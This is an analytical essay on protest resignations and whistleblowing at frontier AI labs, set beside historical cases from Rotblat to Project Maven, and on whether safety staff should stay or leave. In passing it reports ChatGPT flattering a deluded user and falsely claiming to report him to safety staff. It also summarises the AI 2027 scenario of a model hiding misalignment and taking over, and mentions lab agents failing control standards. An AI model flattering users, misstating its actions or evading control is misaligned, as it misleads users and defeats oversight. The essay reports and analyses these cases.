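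There is little sign that the departures slowed the labs, either. OpenAI grew rapidly throughout 2024. When a safety researcher leaves, the lab loses safety work first, and any effect on how fast its models improve is small or indirect.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its models, and would not bend to business or political pressure. This promise is broader than the one in the company's current scaling policy, but both rely on Anthropic's own judgement, and the company now has outside shareholders who may prefer not to wait.

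### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, according to VentureBeat, and the other two were a current and a former Google DeepMind employee. Kokotajlo and William Saunders were among those who signed by name, and six people signed anonymously. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

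The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. Give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, so that employees can raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
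4. Do not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already done much of what the first principle calls for. It dropped its non-disparagement terms on 23 May, twelve days before the letter. The credit belongs to the people who refused to sign and to Vox. Anthropic began removing its non-disparagement clauses in June. The letter, the scandal at OpenAI, or both may have led it to act sooner.

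California's SB 53 partly enacts the second principle by requiring large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, though only inside the company. The letter deserves some credit for explaining, as The Spokesman-Review reported, why ordinary whistleblower law was not enough. In Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024) cited the letter when they wrote to Altman that summer, but they attributed Kokotajlo's own loss of confidence in OpenAI to all the signatories.

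No frontier lab appears to have adopted the fourth principle, which is the most demanding. Accepting it would let employees decide when internal processes had failed. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026 over their handling of sensitive information, so its staff can hardly assume that the principle applies there.

### Saunders in the Senate

Saunders and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed in 2021, were two of the four witnesses at the Senate hearing of 17 September 2024. Besides warning about OpenAI's security and readiness, Saunders told the senators that the company's newest model was the first to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI had disclosed this itself when it released the model a few days earlier. He asked for independent testing and whistleblower protections.

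Eight months after Saunders testified, Chuck Grassley introduced a whistleblower bill close to what Saunders had wanted, but Congress has still not passed it. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the hearing, had published a plan for licensing advanced AI a year earlier, so Saunders did not have to win them over. In September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, they were still pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The timing suggests that sudden public alarm gave them a better opening than two years of testimony had.

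Saunders put specific allegations on the public record, where a false statement could have had legal consequences. His account is therefore more useful to a later investigator than a thread on X, though it led to no law.

### The fight over OpenAI's structure

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Gretchen Krueger, Richard Ngo, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler, submitted a friend-of-the-court brief in the case. They wrote that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit people like them.

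Later that month, nine former employees joined more than 30 experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene (Goldman, 2025). On 5 May, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

This is the most important change to follow any of the former employees' campaigns, but despite the timing, they deserve only part of the credit. The attorneys general had the power to block OpenAI's restructuring plan, and Delaware's had been examining it since 2024, before either document existed. Musk's lawsuit and a coalition of Californian charities also challenged the plan. Of these parties, only the former employees could offer first-hand evidence that OpenAI had made promises to its own staff about its structure. The final arrangement, in October 2025, was a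 compromise in which the nonprofit can appoint the company's board but owns only about a quarter of the company.

At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever testified about Altman's alleged dishonesty. By then OpenAI had settled its new structure with the attorneys general, so his testimony had little chance of affecting it.

### AI 2027 and Adler's essays

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed fictional account of how the next few years might go. In it, a company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research until the agents are doing nearly all of it. Its researchers find signs that their best model is misaligned and hiding it. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

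The US vice-president, JD Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario, but there is no sign that it changed American policy, which remained hands-off. It had a clearer effect on how journalists explain the danger. The day after Coxon resigned, NPR's Pfeiffer and Huo used Kokotajlo's explanation of how an AI takeover could happen. He said that no one could recover from a loss of control once AI systems had enough power over things like factories and weapons.

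Kokotajlo has changed his forecast several times. When AI 2027 appeared, he thought 2028 was about the midpoint of his expectations. By late 2025 he was saying "around 2030". In November 2026, after METR reported on how much AI was accelerating AI research, he made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline scenario, according to Zvi's *AI #194*. An intelligence explosion is a rapid run of AI systems improving their successors. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but these shifts make it hard for a lawmaker to plan around any one date. Zvi warns readers not to treat such predictions as assurances.

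Adler has worked on smaller questions whose answers are easier to check. In October 2025 he published an analysis of ChatGPT's conversations with Allan Brooks, a Canadian. For three weeks, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks's delusion that he had made a great mathematical discovery. Adler tested a sample of 200 of the chatbot's messages using classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop and had made public. More than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. ChatGPT had also told Brooks that it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI's safety staff, which it could not do. The analysis required no confidential information, and OpenAI could have run the same test.

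Later that month Adler wrote in the New York Times that the public should not simply trust OpenAI's claim to have made ChatGPT safe enough for erotic conversations. He wanted the company to publish regular figures on users' mental health. OpenAI had released its first such figures the day before, but Adler noted that they included no earlier months for comparison. OpenAI then postponed the erotic feature and reportedly shelved it in March 2026. Adler may have influenced the decision, but Ryan Beiermeister, who was much closer to it, had reportedly objected from inside the company.

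### Coxon and the call for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon's resignation thread of 8 September 2026, Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) describes this as an industry call that "followed Coxon's warnings", but the executives had other reasons, including the incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents and the July petition for pacing. Altman wrote that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026). Coxon probably influenced the timing of Amodei's essay more than the views in it.

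Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety". The same article reports that his chief financial officer had told staff the month before that a listing was likely in 2027, so safety concerns may have strengthened a decision that OpenAI was already leaning towards.

The executives' agreement has produced few binding commitments. In late November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree to stay within common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development* described this as a proposal that Altman hoped the field would agree to.

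### The New York City Council hearing

Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, appeared remotely. Coxon said he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. He supported slowing frontier model development. He thought a "kill switch" for rogue systems, one of the council's ideas, might help only in the short term, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

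The council was considering ten AI bills that day, CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reported. One would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. Another would require outside validation of some AI systems before companies could use them in the city. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) described the package ten days before Coxon testified, so his testimony did not inspire it. His resignation may have helped prompt it, since the council's speaker, Julie Menin, announced the bills less than three weeks after he resigned and invited him to testify.

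The hearing did get companies to answer questions in public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not attend, and Menin said she would go to court. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development, said companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people would keep them under control. Critics can now hold OpenAI to that standard, which its agents had failed to meet that summer. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that when Dwyer was asked about the dismissed researchers, she said she had not been involved and that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation.

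In November the council voted 44 to 5 for a bill, sponsored by Menin, to stop businesses using personal data to charge customers different prices. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* presents the bill as consumer protection, and the bill is unrelated to what the former researchers said. The council does not appear to have passed the whistleblower or kill-switch bills by early December.

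The national elections in November are even harder to connect to any one person. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined the two subjects, the results don't distinguish voters who were thinking about extinction from those who were thinking about their electricity bills.

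### Coxon after the hearing

On 13 November Coxon posted about a chart from Anthropic's investor presentation, which he called "a major factor" in his decision to leave. His post had more than a million views, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026). The chart plots Anthropic's "compute multiplier" for pretraining on code. A multiplier of 4 means the company can train the same model with a quarter of the computing. The line runs to October 2026, after he had left, so he presumably meant an earlier version or the trend.

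Coxon thought the curve showed that progress was accelerating. He asked for a pause on the most advanced models in 2027 so that competitors could catch up, which is close to the opposite of Anthropic's reason for staying ahead. But the vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote describes the points as internal approximations for illustration only. Omar Khattab, a researcher at MIT, thought the chart therefore had no content, while a former Anthropic employee argued that it was worth taking seriously. Coxon said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but would not break his confidentiality agreement.

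Five days later, Anthropic priced its shares above its initial range. Coxon's warning did not deter investors, and a chart showing steadily falling training costs may well have attracted some of them.

On the day trading began, he joined protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters who wanted a ban on models that can build their successors by themselves. He told AFP, in an interview carried by The Standard as *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), that he would like to do safety research but thought there was no longer enough time, and that "the only thing that will slow down the AI companies is political action". He planned to work for a nonprofit. Ten days earlier, at Stanford, he had said that he was not sure he had been right to leave, that he might have had more impact by staying at Anthropic to work on safety, and that "maybe I'll go back", according to NDTV's *I Like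 Money, Bro*.

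## Earlier resignations in protest

Scientists, engineers and officials resigned over work they thought dangerous or wrong long before frontier AI labs existed. In most of these cases, enough time has passed to see whether the resignation changed anything, which is harder to judge for people who left Anthropic or OpenAI a few months ago.

### Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. At dinner in March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up its own bomb project. Rotblat asked to go home to Britain because, he writes in *Rotblat Account*, "the whole purpose of my being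 in Los Alamos ceased to be."

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier alleging that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily showed that the agents had invented the conversations in it. But he had been visiting someone in Santa Fe for reasons unrelated to the project. His superior, James Chadwick, had approved the visits, but they still broke a security rule, which made Rotblat vulnerable. Mikita Balesni gives a similar account of his dismissal from OpenAI, saying that his employer had authorised the outside contacts that its security staff later held against him.

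The intelligence chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but ordered Rotblat not to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed on Christmas Eve. A box containing his research notes and letters disappeared on the way to New York.

Joseph Rotblat first explained publicly why he left the Manhattan Project in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), more than 40 years after his departure. His silence until then did not mean he had been content with the project. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, could give his reasons as soon as he left Google.

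Rotblat's departure had no effect on the bomb, which the United States tested the following July. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. His colleagues could hardly have followed his example, because they had not heard about it. When he asked some of them why they had stayed, they most often said they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work.

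Rotblat moved into medical physics and later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. His influence came from decades of organising, which he could presumably have done even if he had stayed until 1945, as several of his Pugwash colleagues had.

### The nuclear engineers of 1976

Robert Pollard, an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), coordinated its licensing review of a reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City. He resigned on 13 January 1976. The commission's chairman, William Anders, found out a few minutes later from Mike Wallace of CBS, who was interviewing him on camera, according to an NRC press release (1976). Pollard called the Indian Point plants "an accident waiting to happen". The chairman of the company that built them replied that they had operated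 for twelve years without harming the public, according to TIME's *Weighing the Evidence*.

On 2 February 1976 three managers in General Electric's nuclear division, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, resigned together. They had 54 years' service between them, families to support and no immediate job prospects, according to *Three Mile Island*, a history of the American nuclear debate. Minor was giving up $30,000 a year after sixteen years at the company (*Special Report*). In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) wrote that reactors and nuclear weapons were "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet". He also accused the industry of trying to "confuse and whitewash" the debate over Proposition 15, a measure on California's June ballot that would have restricted new reactors. The three left to campaign for the measure.

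TIME's *The San Jose Three* accepted that the men were sincere but noted that they had offered no new arguments. The men said they had told their superiors about their doubts, which General Electric denied. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group that promoted reverence for life, and Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" them to the dangers. Sceptics now similarly object that AI researchers share a worldview, but that doesn't settle whether a particular safety system works.

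In 1976, the NRC ordered an investigation within a week of Pollard's resignation, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy called all four engineers to testify that February. By the end of March, an NRC task group had concluded that every technical subject Pollard raised had received adequate consideration, the NRC told a New York congressman.

The NRC was judging its own work, but the New York State Energy Office (1977) then carried out a separate review and, in January 1977, agreed with the NRC on all but two points. First, the NRC had put the chance of the most severe tornado it planned for at 1 in 50 million a year, but had not estimated the chance of a weaker one that could still damage safety equipment. Second, two steam lines had only one isolation valve each, which did not appear to meet the NRC's own rules. These valves seal off the reactor building in an accident, and they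 were the first safety problem discussed in Pollard (1976), *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process*. On this evidence, most of Pollard's claims about Indian Point were wrong, but he had found at least one real gap.

The resignations also seem to have changed how the NRC treated dissent. Pollard had complained that managers disregarded the views of individual staff. Four weeks after he quit, Anders sent a memo on an "open door" policy, under which any employee could take a concern to any level of management. An independent committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety also began asking staff at its meetings whether anyone disagreed. NRC's *A Survey of Policies and Procedures* (1978) describes both measures but does not credit Pollard, and it reports no indication that the channels were adequate. By 1978, Pollard was working for the Union of Concerned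 Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power.

Proposition 15 lost by two to one on 8 June, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976). But that year California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of high-level waste. The law is still in force, and in April 2026 a state Assembly committee rejected the latest attempt to get around it, according to Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026). The engineers' publicity probably helped, but the campaign for restrictions had begun without them. Utilities had also cut back on reactor orders before the engineers resigned. They ordered 44 reactors in 1973 and only 11 between 1975 and 1978.

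### David Parnas and missile defence

In May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, appointed the computer scientist David Parnas to a panel on the system's computing needs. Parnas had consulted on American defence projects for years and did not oppose military work. He resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays with his letter, explaining why the software could not be trustworthy. The essays formed the basis of his paper *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. His main argument was that nobody could ever test the system realistically, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985).

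Leaving cost him a fee of $1,000 a day. He kept his university post, but he told the Los Angeles Times that he was staking his professional reputation on the claim that the project would fail (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*).

The essays dealt with software in general, so readers could assess them without secret information. This is a great advantage over a letter such as Mrinank Sharma's, whose specifics remain in documents he cannot share, but it also made the argument easier to attack. John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at Stanford, wrote in July that scientists who called the software impossible were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against the project (McCarthy (1985)). The charge is weak against Parnas, since reliable software was his field.

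Parnas's letter and essays reached Reagan's National Security Council staff and are listed in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985). In December he told a congressional committee that the country could never have confidence in the software, according to Gordon (1985), *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. The same month his former colleagues on the panel, now called the Eastport Study Group, delivered *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization*, which was meant to recommend a research programme for the battle-management problem.

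Work continued until the 1990s, and nobody built the shield Reagan had described. Parnas's forecast was right, but the project's cost and the end of the Cold War explain its failure much better than his resignation does.

### Diplomats, and what going public costs

George Kenney resigned from the US State Department in August 1992 because he thought the United States was doing too little to stop the killing in Bosnia. Three colleagues, Marshall Harris, Jon Western and Stephen Walker, followed in August 1993. All four were in their thirties and gave up secure careers, according to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017). Their resignations shocked Washington, but the United States did not lead a serious bombing campaign against the Bosnian Serbs until 1995, after the massacre at Srebrenica.

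Three more American diplomats, John Brady Kiesling, John Brown and Ann Wright, resigned in the three weeks before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, but their resignations did not delay it. In Britain, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned because she thought the war was unlawful without a second UN resolution. She wrote that an unlawful use of force on such a scale "amounts to the crime of aggression".

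Wilmshurst did not go to the press, and her resignation letter became public only in 2005. It then proved more useful than a public protest might have been, because she knew the legal advice and wrote the letter at the time. In it she said her view matched what the Foreign Office's lawyers had consistently advised. In 2010 she and her former superior, Michael Wood, who had stayed in his post, both told the official inquiry into the war that they had considered it unlawful.

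*Resignation in Protest* (1975), by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck, covers resignations by American and British officials in the twentieth century. They counted a resignation as a protest if the person made public, attributable criticism between six months before leaving and two years after. The figures below are from a review of the book (Shapiro 1976, *Book Review*).

| | United States | Britain |
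|---|---|---|
| Share of resigning officials who went public | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Public resigners who regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

An American official who resigned quietly was nearly seven times as likely to recover their former rank as one who protested. Of the American protesters, 11.8% returned to government in any capacity, compared with 35.8% of those who resigned quietly. Protest carried no visible penalty in Britain. Weisband and Franck thought the main reason was that a British minister who resigns keeps a seat in Parliament, and with it a job and a platform. They wanted American cabinet members to come from Congress for the same reason.

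Shapiro doubts that the figures show a penalty for speaking out. Some protesters may have been too disillusioned to want another government job, and others may have lost their chance because a different party came to power. He also thinks Weisband and Franck were too hard on people who left quietly. Thomas Jefferson left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without attacking him, organised an opposition party and eventually defeated the policies he disliked. Shapiro's objections limit what can be concluded from the figures, but a gap of 3% to 20% is large, and fear of such a penalty would explain why so few Americans spoke up.

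The study's definition would also reclassify some AI researchers. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI quietly, but Weisband and Franck might well have classed him as a protester because he gave sworn evidence against Sam Altman about 17 months later.

American officials may now be more willing to resign in protest. A report by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, covered by Common Dreams, documents dozens of public protest resignations during Donald Trump's second term. The group calls this level "without known precedent", although nobody seems to have repeated Weisband and Franck's count to check.

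### Google staff and Project Maven

In 2018 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 declared in a petition that Google "should not be in the business of war", and Gizmodo reported in May that about a dozen were resigning. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

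This protest produced a quicker and clearer result than any other case here. The dozen resignations probably mattered less than the thousands of signatures, because Google still had to keep the employees who signed. But the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. The ban on weapons work that the employees won was a company policy, which Google could change and has since dropped. Alex Turner complained about this after he resigned.

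### Conditions for an effect

The table compares the six cases on four conditions that might help a resignation to change policy.

| Case | Technical standing | Others leaving too | Somebody able to act | Decision still open | Effect on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | Yes | None | Nobody he could tell | No | None |
| Nuclear engineers, 1976 | Yes | Four in three weeks | NRC, Congress, California | Yes | New channels for dissent; perhaps a state law |
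| Parnas, 1985 | Yes | None | Congress | Yes | None visible |
| Bosnia, 1992–93 | Yes | Four in a year | The president | Yes | None for two years |
| Iraq, 2003 | Yes | Three in three weeks, and Wilmshurst | The two governments | Barely | None |
| Maven, 2018 | Yes | About a dozen | Google | Yes | Contract not renewed |

The table can only suggest what matters, because these are famous cases and people tend to forget resignations that nobody noticed. All the resigners had technical standing, so it doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. It seems to get a resigner heard. Parnas would not have reached a congressional committee without it, but Congress kept funding the research.

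Resigning together helps attract attention. In March 1976 the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency (1976) wrote to the NRC's chairman that the four engineers' resignations raised "serious doubt" about how diligently the commission had done its job. One engineer's resignation might not have prompted a letter from another state's regulator. But the diplomats also left in groups and achieved little.

The last two conditions seem to matter more. In 1976 and 2018, somebody still had a decision to make and could side with the protesters without admitting a mistake. California's legislators had not yet settled their policy on new reactors, and Google only had to let a contract expire. George W. Bush and Tony Blair had the power to call off the invasion of Iraq, but had already committed themselves to it. Turner faced a similar disadvantage, since Google had signed its Pentagon contract before he left.

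Watergate also shows how much the effect of a resignation depends on what other institutions do. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating him. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Shapiro credits the two men with helping to force Nixon to surrender his tapes and with starting the House's impeachment inquiry. Congress had the power to investigate and remove the president, and the public was already paying attention.

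Coxon's resignation met some of these conditions. He left when people were already worried about AI, and New York's council was ready to hold hearings. But no public body could have ordered the pause he wanted.

### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

The people who resigned earlier mostly gave up a salary and a career. Someone leaving a frontier lab may have shares worth millions, which can pay for years of unpaid campaigning. But equity also gave OpenAI a hold over Daniel Kokotajlo that General Electric did not have over Minor once he had resigned.

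AI researchers can also move to a rival more easily. A diplomat who quits the State Department over Iraq cannot do the same job for another employer, which is partly why Weisband and Franck could measure success by whether people returned to government. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI and was doing similar work at Anthropic within weeks. Weisband and Franck's American figures therefore probably overstate how much a protest harms an AI researcher's career. Being able to move easily ought to make protest more common. Demand for their skills also gives researchers who are still employed bargaining power that the diplomats never had, and Google's staff used it in 2018.

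The largest difference is that AI has no equivalent of the NRC, which licensed reactors and could stop them operating. The NRC had already refused to let another Indian Point reactor run until the owner improved its safety. When Pollard made his allegations, the NRC had the documents and the engineers to examine each one, and New York could check the answers. No American agency licenses frontier models or has a comparable staff of inspectors, and embedded assessors see what the lab agrees to show them. Pollard had a point-by-point answer from an outside body within a year, but no outside body has examined Leike's complaint that his team was short of compute, more than two years after he made it.

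## Whether to stay or leave

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger largely agree about how dangerous AI is, but Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger and Hubinger still leads alignment science there. Dario Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon and then published a plan to keep building. From this, paddo concluded that the disagreement "was never about the facts". Much of the disagreement is about what a worried employee should do.

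### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called the two choices exit and voice. People who are unhappy with a failing organisation can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). He used the distinction to explain why the Nigerian railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it for freight. He argued that the customers who minded bad service most switched to lorries, so the railway, which could rely on public money, lost the people who would have complained loudest. He thought state schools could decline in the same way when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private ones.

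Frontier labs fit this pattern well, because the researchers best able to object can easily find similar work elsewhere. Six former OpenAI employees, Jan Leike, William Saunders, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills, Todor Markov and Andrea Vallone, were at Anthropic by July 2026, according to a copy of the signatory list from that month's petition for pacing (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). They may do more good there, but OpenAI's managers no longer face their objections from inside the company.

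Hirschman argued that managers listen more to a critic who could leave and might, so he did not conclude that leaving should be difficult. The threat works only if it is believable and the managers care about the loss. A lab probably cares much more about losing its head of pretraining than about losing a policy researcher, although the policy researcher may be more likely to threaten to go. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, thinks the labs do care. He says they are "scared their staff are going to conclude that they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people.

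Loyalty delays people's exit, which gives their objections time to work, but it can also keep them too long. Hirschman was writing during the Vietnam War, when officials with private doubts stayed in Lyndon Johnson's government. He noticed that when an organisation can harm even the people who leave it, worse conduct can seem a stronger reason to stay and prevent something worse. Staying for the sake of a career can then look like public spirit. Lab staff are especially susceptible to this reasoning because resigning from an AI company wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe it caused.

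### The case for staying

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is one of the most detailed defences of working at a lab. Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. In late 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause this. He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

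Access was part of the attraction for him. He had written about AI from a distance for years and wanted to learn what he was missing about the alignment problem. Access also lets staff catch problems early, as OpenAI's staff did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Influence is harder to demonstrate. Carlsmith lists useful things that labs are unusually well placed to do, such as studying alignment on the most capable models, publishing evidence of alarming behaviour, and supporting regulation or a pause. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them, but he is wary of relying on the company to act at great cost to its business, which is probably when its choices would matter most.

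A draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026 is a useful test of staff influence. According to Wiblin, only the commerce secretary could have asked to halt a dangerous training run, by convincing a single federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and each order would have lapsed after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state laws on frontier AI. After fierce criticism online, Amodei said the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Wiblin doubts that the new version will let states stop training, and he urges people inside Anthropic to keep objecting. Their success would be good evidence for staying. But so far the concession seems to have followed public criticism, and Wiblin complains that the secrecy made it hard for insiders to object.

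Another argument for staying is that the replacement might care less about safety. This is persuasive for jobs that involve judgement, such as deciding whether a test result is bad enough to delay a launch, but much weaker for jobs that a dozen applicants would do equally well. An engineer who says that quitting would not slow the AI race, because the lab would soon fill the post, is also implying that staying achieves little.

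80,000 Hours has long recommended some safety jobs at frontier labs, while warning that work that mainly makes models more capable may do harm.

### The case for leaving

The simplest argument for leaving is that employees' work makes the lab stronger. Carlsmith accepts that, by default, a new employee adds to whatever the institution is doing, so working for a harmful company is likely to be harmful. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. He also says a company's overall effect does not settle whether to work there, since someone's own work can do good inside a harmful institution.

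That seems right, but people can misjudge whether their own work makes AI safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as alignment research and then helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Coxon asked researchers more bluntly whether they wanted to start a superintelligent training run "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", as quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

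Well-known safety researchers also lend a lab respectability. Carlsmith worried that people would take his move as a stronger endorsement of Anthropic than he intended, so he published an essay on his disagreements with the company. Most new employees don't write one, and an investor or regulator may notice only the names on the staff list. He also concedes that Anthropic may already employ too much of the AI safety community, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company. He joined anyway because he thought the job suited him better than the alternatives.

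A job can also bias a person's judgement. Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. A reader objected that someone helping to judge a model should not stand to lose a fortune if it proved unsafe. Carlsmith replied that he would accept the equity for now and keep thinking about it, for reasons that included donations, his family and his future freedom. The reader's concern seems justified. Shaya Zarkesh recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he had left Anthropic, so an employee's sense of being unbiased is not much reassurance. Colleagues may influence judgement as much as money does, and donating equity would not remove their influence.

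The last main argument concerns freedom to speak. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that his writing about his work there would need its approval, and that he could otherwise write freely as long as he spoke only for himself. The arrangement seems to have worked, since he published an essay on restraining AI development in March 2026. But few employees can negotiate such terms, and OpenAI's dismissals that October were a warning to critics who stay. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals left everyone at the company "guessing where the line is". Employees who leave no longer have to fear dismissal, but they are still bound by confidentiality.

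One reader said that Carlsmith's essay reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, although Carlsmith concludes the opposite, and suggested that he lobby for an international treaty instead. The essay has a gap here, because Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere but declines to explain his thinking on it. The reader also claimed that Carlsmith knows "deep down" that the job is unconscionable, but this is only a guess about his motives.

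Coxon is the best-known advocate of leaving, but he asked less of his colleagues than he did himself. Nolan describes his thread as a call for other employees to follow his lead, but in the words she quotes, he asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Employees can call for different conditions without resigning, and a lab may listen more closely to researchers it still needs.

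### Acting together

A lab can replace one researcher but not most of its staff. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to him, Greg Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow. About 95% of the staff eventually signed a letter saying they might accept unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men, and the board gave in.

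Hirschman thought this kind of threat would work. The employees had somewhere to go, OpenAI could not have survived losing them, and they had said in the letter exactly what would make them stay. The threat may have been partly a bluff, since Business Insider reported the next month that many of them did not want to work for Microsoft, but the board could not safely find out whether it was.

The threat did not help safety critics. Staff used it to support a chief executive whom the directors had accused of not being candid with them, and against the only body that could dismiss him. Many employees had good reason to be angry, because the board had barely explained its decision. They also had money at stake, since investors were about to buy staff shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Employees who act together can force a lab to do almost anything, but only if most of them want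 it.

In early 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint open letter against the Pentagon's demand for AI without Anthropic's limits on military use. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if employees did not know where their counterparts stood. Both companies still signed classified contracts within about two months, even though the letter had shown employees where their counterparts stood.

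### The Pacing the Frontier letter

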